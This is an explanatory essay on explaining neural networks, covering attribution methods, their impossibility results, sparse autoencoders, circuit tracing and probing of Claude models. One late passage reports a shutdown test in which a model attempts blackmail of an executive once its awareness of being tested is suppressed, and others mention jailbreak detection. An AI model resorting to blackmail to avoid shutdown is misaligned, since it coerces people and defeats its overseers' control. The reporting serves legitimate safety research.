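Suppose a network outputs 1 to approve a loan if the applicant's income or collateral is high, and 0 to refuse it otherwise. We compare an applicant who has both with a baseline applicant who has neither. Starting from the baseline, adding high income first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after high collateral changes nothing. The Shapley value of income is the average of these two effects, 0.5, and collateral has the same value. But removing either one alone from the original applicant leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough for approval.

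Now suppose the network requires both inputs. Income adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each input again gets 0.5.

| | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output with income only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with collateral only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change when one input is deleted | 0 | −1 |

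Shapley values divide the difference between this applicant's outcome and the baseline among the inputs, while deletion tests whether her approval depends on one input when the other stays the same. If she is about to sell her collateral, she needs the deletion result, because she would keep the loan under one rule and lose it under the other. The gradient would be zero under both rules, because a tiny change in a high income has no effect.

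Even the 0.5 depends on the baseline. Suppose the bank instead uses past applicants as the baseline, half of whom had high incomes and, independently, half had high collateral. Under the first rule, three quarters of them would get the loan. That leaves only 0.25 to divide between the two inputs, so each gets 0.125.

One remedy is to score inputs in groups. Under either rule, removing income and collateral together turns the approval into a refusal. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that group scores can capture some very simple functions of correlated inputs that scores for single inputs cannot.

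### Whether the explanation depends on the network

In 2018, many researchers judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that produces the same maps despite these changes can't be used to find out what a network has learned.

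The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained network. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, so an analyst judging by eye could easily have accepted the map, even though its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

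Later researchers found problems with the tests themselves. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to it, and similar maps would then be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

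Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the test for giving high scores to maps that change a lot, so that a method that produces pure noise scores extremely well. They also measured how well each map predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image, and guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient. Some similarity should remain when only the later layers are randomised. If the earlier layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after randomisation.

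Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the random-weights test only as a complementary diagnostic. The warning against judging maps by eye has held up well, but the ranking of methods has not, because the same method can fail on one task and pass on another.

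### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and the direction of each input's effect, but not on the exact numbers, because the methods use different scales.

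To measure how often this happens, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient and integrated gradients. On a network that predicted the risk category of criminal defendants from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that were negatively correlated with each other for some defendants. On a network that sorted news by topic, they compared the 11 highest-ranked words in each text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both rankings. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

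Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of cases, people justified their choice by citing the method's theory or publication date, and in another third they cited how well the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested a metric such as faithfulness.

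A disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. In the example with income and collateral, a gradient of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5 are both correct. It is a mistake to treat both as measures of a single quantity called "importance" and then choose the more convincing one. Choosing by metric isn't easy either, since *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but methods that agree may still not tell the applicant what would happen if she sold her collateral.

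### What attributions cannot tell anyone

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general result about such questions. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

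Suppose a network's score depends only on income, an applicant's score is 0.31, and the average score, used as the baseline, is 0.50. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be −0.19. It would be −0.19 whether a slightly higher income raised or lowered her score, because the attribution compares her with the baseline and doesn't measure the effect of a small change in her income. But many people would read a negative number as advice to earn more.

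The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. It assumes that the inputs are continuous, that the baseline data include some values outside the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the class has both.

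Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Let the specificity be the probability of recognising a rising score and the sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The same limit applies when someone wants to know whether the output responds to an input at all. People use attributions for this purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

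The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 examples. To find the right answers, they varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and ran the network on the results. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, so the results are little guide to how badly SHAP would do on a large one, but they show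 that attributions can also fail on networks trained on real data.

All these methods describe a linear model's behaviour correctly. For other models, the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, people can run the model on the changes that interest them instead of using attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms, whether changes of 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

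The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs, such as income and tax paid, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining a network that relies on one of these inputs can produce an equally accurate network that relies on the other, so a ranking that is faithful to the first network may be wrong about the second.

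### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation might help people make decisions even if it doesn't let them predict the network's behaviour. The best recent test of this is by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, judge whether cases were risky. The cases came from four public datasets and a fifth dataset of real financial transactions. For each case, participants saw a model's score, sometimes with a bar chart of Shapley values and a short explanation in words, then made a decision and rated their confidence in it. The researchers varied which of eight versions of Shapley values appeared, kept the screen otherwise the same, and collected 3,735 reviews.

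None of the eight versions made the participants more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Automatic measures of faithfulness and simplicity did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system's output too readily, but higher confidence alone does not show that people accepted more of the model's mistakes. Their preprint has an unusually realistic design and is good evidence that SHAP does not produce large gains in this kind of work, though with only 37 participants it can't rule out a small benefit.

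Other experiments have found benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with the help of an AI system. They were reliably more accurate when LIME highlighted the important words, but they also became more accurate when the highlighted words were random, perhaps because any highlighting made them more willing to follow the system. The random highlights resemble those of a system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which improved decisions without revealing anything about the model. A company that wants better decisions may accept this, but the experiment is no evidence that its staff understand the system.

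### Using interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. As Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues summarise the case in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), nobody can guarantee that a post-hoc explanation is faithful, whereas an interpretable model's rule is itself the explanation. Rudin also rejects the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate in practice.

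The experiments by Krishna and colleagues happen to support her on loans. They trained several models on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, including a neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability. The logistic regression classified 74 percent of the test cases correctly, and the neural network 70 percent. The test set contained only 200 applicants, so the difference is about eight people and may be due to chance. On the data about criminal defendants, both models reached 84 percent. A bank with data like these would gain little from a neural network, and it would have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which it could avoid by using logistic regression.

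Madsen and colleagues reply that many companies lack the expertise to develop their own interpretable models. Basic ones, such as decision trees, cannot match pre-trained language models at the tasks companies use those models for. This is the strongest reply to Rudin, especially for open-ended language. The effect of a word depends on the words around it, whereas income means the same thing on every loan form. Nobody knows of a readable set of rules that can hold a conversation or summarise an arbitrary document as well as a large network.

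Researchers have tried to make language systems partly interpretable. Madsen and colleagues describe networks that answer a question by first writing a short program, such as one that finds the relevant items, filters them and picks the largest number. A person can read the program, but a smaller neural network carries out each step, and the network for a step named "filter" may not actually filter anything.

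## Explaining what happens inside a network

Researchers have to look at the activations inside a step named "filter" to find out whether it filters anything. In mechanistic interpretability, they read activations, change them, and try to break them down into parts that a person can name.

### Probes and interventions

Most of the probes that researchers use to read a property from activations are linear. To make one, they run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, record the activations h₁, h₂ and so on at one layer, and fit the weights and the constant in

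score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A standard function then converts the score into a probability.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a layer with two units records that an applicant is self-employed, and the fitted probe is h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5. An applicant with activations of 1.4 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 percent probability of being self-employed.

To test whether the network uses this information, researchers change the activations and run the rest of the network. The probe's weights, 1 and −2, define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can push the activations along this direction (steering) or remove their component along it (ablation). Ablation changes the applicant's activations from 1.4 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.6. Her probe score is then −0.5, as any applicant's would be after ablation.

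After this change, a unit in the next layer with weights of 2 and 1 still receives 3.0, but the input to a unit with weights of 1 and −1 falls from 1.2 to 0.6. If every unit in the next layer had weights in the ratio 2 to 1, the probe would still be accurate, but the network would not use the information the probe detects.

Interventions can mislead too. Changing activations too strongly can produce patterns that no real input would, as may have happened in the mortgage study. Ablation can also damage something unrelated that lies along the same direction, so careful researchers repeat the experiment with random directions.

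Probes are also limited to finding what researchers have already thought to look for. To discover what else a network represents, researchers have to divide its activations into meaningful parts, and the obvious choice is to treat each neuron as one part.

### Neurons with several jobs

Many neurons in early image classifiers seemed to respond to one kind of thing, such as a curve or a dog's head, but others did not. The most famous exception, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they cannot tell from its activation alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

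The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as a direction across many neurons, rather than with its own neuron.

Two numbers are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a layer passes on only two numbers but has to record three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

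A unit in the next layer can detect A by using A's coordinates as its weights, and other units can do the same for B and C. When only A is present, the unit for A receives 1 and the other two receive −0.5, which they replace with zero. The network can therefore distinguish three features using two numbers, as long as only one feature occurs at a time. When A and B occur together, the layer passes on (0.5, 0.87), so their units each receive only 0.5. This weaker signal does little harm if A and B rarely occur together, and most pairs of things, such as Dallas and glucose, rarely do. A layer with thousands of numbers instead of two can have far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

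The first of the two numbers is hard to interpret on its own, because all three features change it. If large networks work like this, researchers have to recover the directions before they can understand anything else.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover these directions. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x at one layer and calculates how strongly each feature i on its list is present:

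fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a set of weights and bᵢ a constant. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with a length of 1, and c is a constant. The list is usually much longer than x. Training adjusts all these weights, constants and directions to make the following sum as small as possible over a large collection of activations:

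‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. If λ is 0.1, a feature with a strength of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty, so including it lowers the total only if it reduces the error by more than 0.05.

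Researchers label the autoencoder's features after training, rather than specifying them in advance. They look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label such as "Texas". The label can be wrong or too coarse, and the feature itself may be an artefact of the penalty. When A and B occur together in the earlier example, the correct reconstruction uses both at a strength of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. An extra feature for "A and B together", with the direction (0.5, 0.87), would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of λ. If A and B occur together often enough, training therefore favours adding this feature, even though the network does not have it.

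*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that such errors can be severe. The researchers made synthetic data from features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features are real. Reconstructions of real activations are also incomplete, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) call the unexplained part "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

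### From Dallas to Austin

To explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to find out which features activate which others, not just list the features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drawing these connections as an "attribution graph". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

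Claude is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, while blocks of neurons process each token's list separately. Each layer adds its results to the numbers already in the lists. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to predict the next token.

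Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features predict what each block of neurons will add to the list, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones. The training formula again combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

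These features are only a rough substitute for the neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a smaller model's neurons with them, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. They therefore make two corrections for each prompt they study. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine where the attention layers move information. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

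With these choices fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the second feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

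One of the graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes correctly with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin" as the next word. A direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which skips the Texas step, also contributes.

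These findings describe the substitute. To test whether the original model works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues changed the corresponding activations in Claude itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
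| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, Lindsey and colleagues used California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing result, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain that answer. Some of the other agreement with the graph is weaker evidence than it seems. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

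The graph may still exaggerate the shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy model with a known circuit and found that the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, because the sparsity penalty favors the replacement. The output stays the same, but the graph then misrepresents how the model computed it. This error would hide an intermediate step rather than invent one, so it doesn't threaten the finding about Texas. But part of the direct connection from Dallas to Austin could be a two-step computation that the transcoder collapsed into one step.

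The same method has found unexpected mechanisms, including planning in a model that produces one token at a time. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally with "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

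### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and they present only successes. They say that even in those cases, the published account captures a small fraction of what the model did.

The largest omission is attention. The method copies the original model's choices about where to move information, so it cannot explain them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, correctly choosing option B, 1945. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from a feature that marks a token as following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in the attention layers. The researchers later found features that respond to correct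 answers, but could only guess at the rest.

Error nodes can also hide the most important step. When a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the garbled words was an error node, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

Inactive features are also a problem, because the graphs normally show only active ones. When someone asks Claude a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Claude invents an answer about someone whose name it merely recognises, this is partly because a "can't answer" feature was inactive when it should have been active. Researchers can add such a feature to the graph, but only if they already suspect it matters.

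The corrected substitute can also respond differently from the original when researchers make the same change to both. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grow considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing dangerous in a model would be only very modest evidence that it is safe, because the method could easily have missed something.

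### The move to simpler methods

One way to test an explanation of a network's internals is to see whether it helps with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. To detect harmful intent in users' prompts, they trained linear probes on the raw activations and other probes on a few SAE features. They then tested both on new kinds of "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get round a model's safety training. The probes on raw activations performed almost perfectly and beat the ones that used features. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

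*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion over a wider range of tasks. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed to help find misleading correlations and low-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. The paper shares two authors with the DeepMind post, so the results are not fully independent.

Both studies tested sparse autoencoders on properties that researchers had already chosen and labelled, which gives probes an obvious advantage. The forum discussion *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* points out that the results matter much less to someone who only wants to discover unexpected features. For example, no one would have trained a probe for "rabbit" at a line break without already suspecting that the model planned its rhymes. This is a fair point, but it makes sparse autoencoders harder to evaluate, because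 researchers need some other way to tell real discoveries from artefacts. The best method they have is intervention, as in the swap from Texas to California.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and is an author of both papers, has since given up on complete reverse engineering. He told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that the idea of fully understanding a model had not worked out, and that he saw no realistic prospect of the strong safety guarantees some people wanted from interpretability. He called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective, and recommended combining several imperfect methods.

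Later that year his team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or steering. It recommends developing more complicated methods only if these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

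This is a change of goal more than a conclusion that networks cannot be understood. A probe that detects harmful prompts almost perfectly is very useful to a company, but it doesn't show how the network recognises harm or what the network does next.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

Cammarata draws a different lesson from the trouble with sparse autoencoders. He helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he and others misread it. In his October 2026 essay, he argues for what he calls a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks already have an understandable function, so researchers can study them directly.

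Part of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the researchers who first studied them, which he blames on flaws in the network's design and weak research tools. He retrained it with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect smaller networks to pack unrelated things together.

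He also reconsiders a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but he now says none of them do. If so, the original example of superposition lacks an essential part, because storing the car feature among dog neurons is useless if the network never retrieves it.

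For language models, he gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

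The two figures are not comparable, because the models, the tools and the criterion for success all changed between them. Cammarata's criterion also leaves a lot to judgement. His example of an offshoot is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job that grew, but a stricter judge could count two. The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks more specific if only its strong activations count. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and says he kept a number in the essay mainly because early readers wanted one.

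He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. The company would benefit commercially if customers believed networks were easy to understand. That interest makes tests with fixed criteria more valuable than estimates from audits, but it is no reason to reject his evidence.

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neuron blocks for each token. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. To test whether weak activations matter, the team first removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those blocks each time the model ran. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. This result justifies much of the attention to strong activations, but it is weaker evidence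 against superposition, which also requires that few features be active at once.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced what activated each neuron and what its output affected, and grouped the cases in which the neuron did the same thing into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but says that even these usually have only a few modes.

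In their last tests, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of what it does. Using only this description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "American places" is too broad but would probably pass, since a random passage is unlikely to mention any.

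A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation word by word. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, then substituted the simulated activations. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage they considered repairable. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These two results are better evidence than the percentages in the essay, because a vague description would do badly on both tests.

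Other researchers' results are mixed. Ameisen and colleagues also found that a neuron's stronger activations are easier to interpret. But when they kept only those activations and compared the neurons with transcoder features, the features did substantially better on every measure. OpenAI's paper on sparse circuits describes ordinary language models as having neurons that match no human concept. These studies used different models from Goodfire's and older tools, so Goodfire could be right about the models it examined. Even then, accurately describing every neuron would leave most of the work undone, because researchers would still have to explain how thousands of them combine to produce one answer.

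### A small set of influential representations

A group at Anthropic has narrowed the problem in another way, by looking for the small part of a model's activity that matters most for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, begins with a measurement like the gradients behind saliency maps. It asks how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer at that token or a later one, t′. The researchers then average the result over tokens and a thousand prompts:

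J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendencies. Combining the average with the weights that convert the final layer into token scores gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The researchers call the sparse combinations of these directions the "J-space". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

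This small part of the activity strongly influences the model's answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the direction for "spider" was active although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" for the one for "ant", the model answered "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that, like the one about Dallas, require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results support the account of the Dallas prompt with a different method that doesn't use a transcoder. In the failed trials, the model may have taken a shortcut or represented the intermediate step differently.

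To test whether activity outside the J-space could have the same effect, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant J-space activity fixed. A probe can therefore detect a concept mostly from activity that has little effect on the answer.

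Another experiment showed that a model can represent something without using it for a given task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all three tasks, but it affected only the first two.

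Suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at each token produced a similar pattern. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

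The lens may also help people check a model for dangerous behaviour. In one scripted test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the scenario. When these directions were removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Recognising that the scenario was artificial had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, and judging the model by the original test alone would have been too optimistic.

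The lens has limits. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in a text, shows up as two words that a person has to connect. When the researchers tested whether a concept could be swapped across different kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language and continent, only 76 of 192 attempts succeeded. That rose to 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without involving the J-space.

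The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes through a shared "global workspace". Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space does some of the same jobs, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), helped to develop the theory, and they note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions. The measurements do not depend on the comparison with the brain. For example, the exchange of "spider" for "ant" is equally good evidence about how the model counts legs with or without the theory.

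## How complete an explanation can be

The account of how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin covers one prompt and captures only a small fraction of what the model did with it. Better tools will presumably capture more, but an explanation short enough for a person to understand probably couldn't cover everything a large network does.

### The compression argument

An explanation that a person can follow has to be far simpler than the network. If it predicted the network's output correctly for every possible input, it would be a simple and complete description of the network's behaviour. So unless that behaviour is simple, the explanation will be wrong about some inputs.

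Most possible decision rules have no short description. Suppose the bank's form has 20 yes/no questions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill it in, and a rule has to approve or refuse each of them. The bank could write any rule as a list of 1,048,576 bits, one for each way, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A shorter description, in any language, is also a string of bits, and there are far fewer short strings than rules. Strings at least 21 bits shorter than the full list could describe fewer than one in a million of the rules. For almost every rule, then, the shortest description is about as long as the list. At eight bits per character, the list would fill more than 40 pages, and reading one page would not help a reader predict the next.

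Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned this reasoning into theorems. Rao measures the simplicity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and treats an explanation as understandable if K is below some limit. If f is the network's function, g is the explanation and c is a constant, the central theorem is

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

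The proof is that if g and f agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

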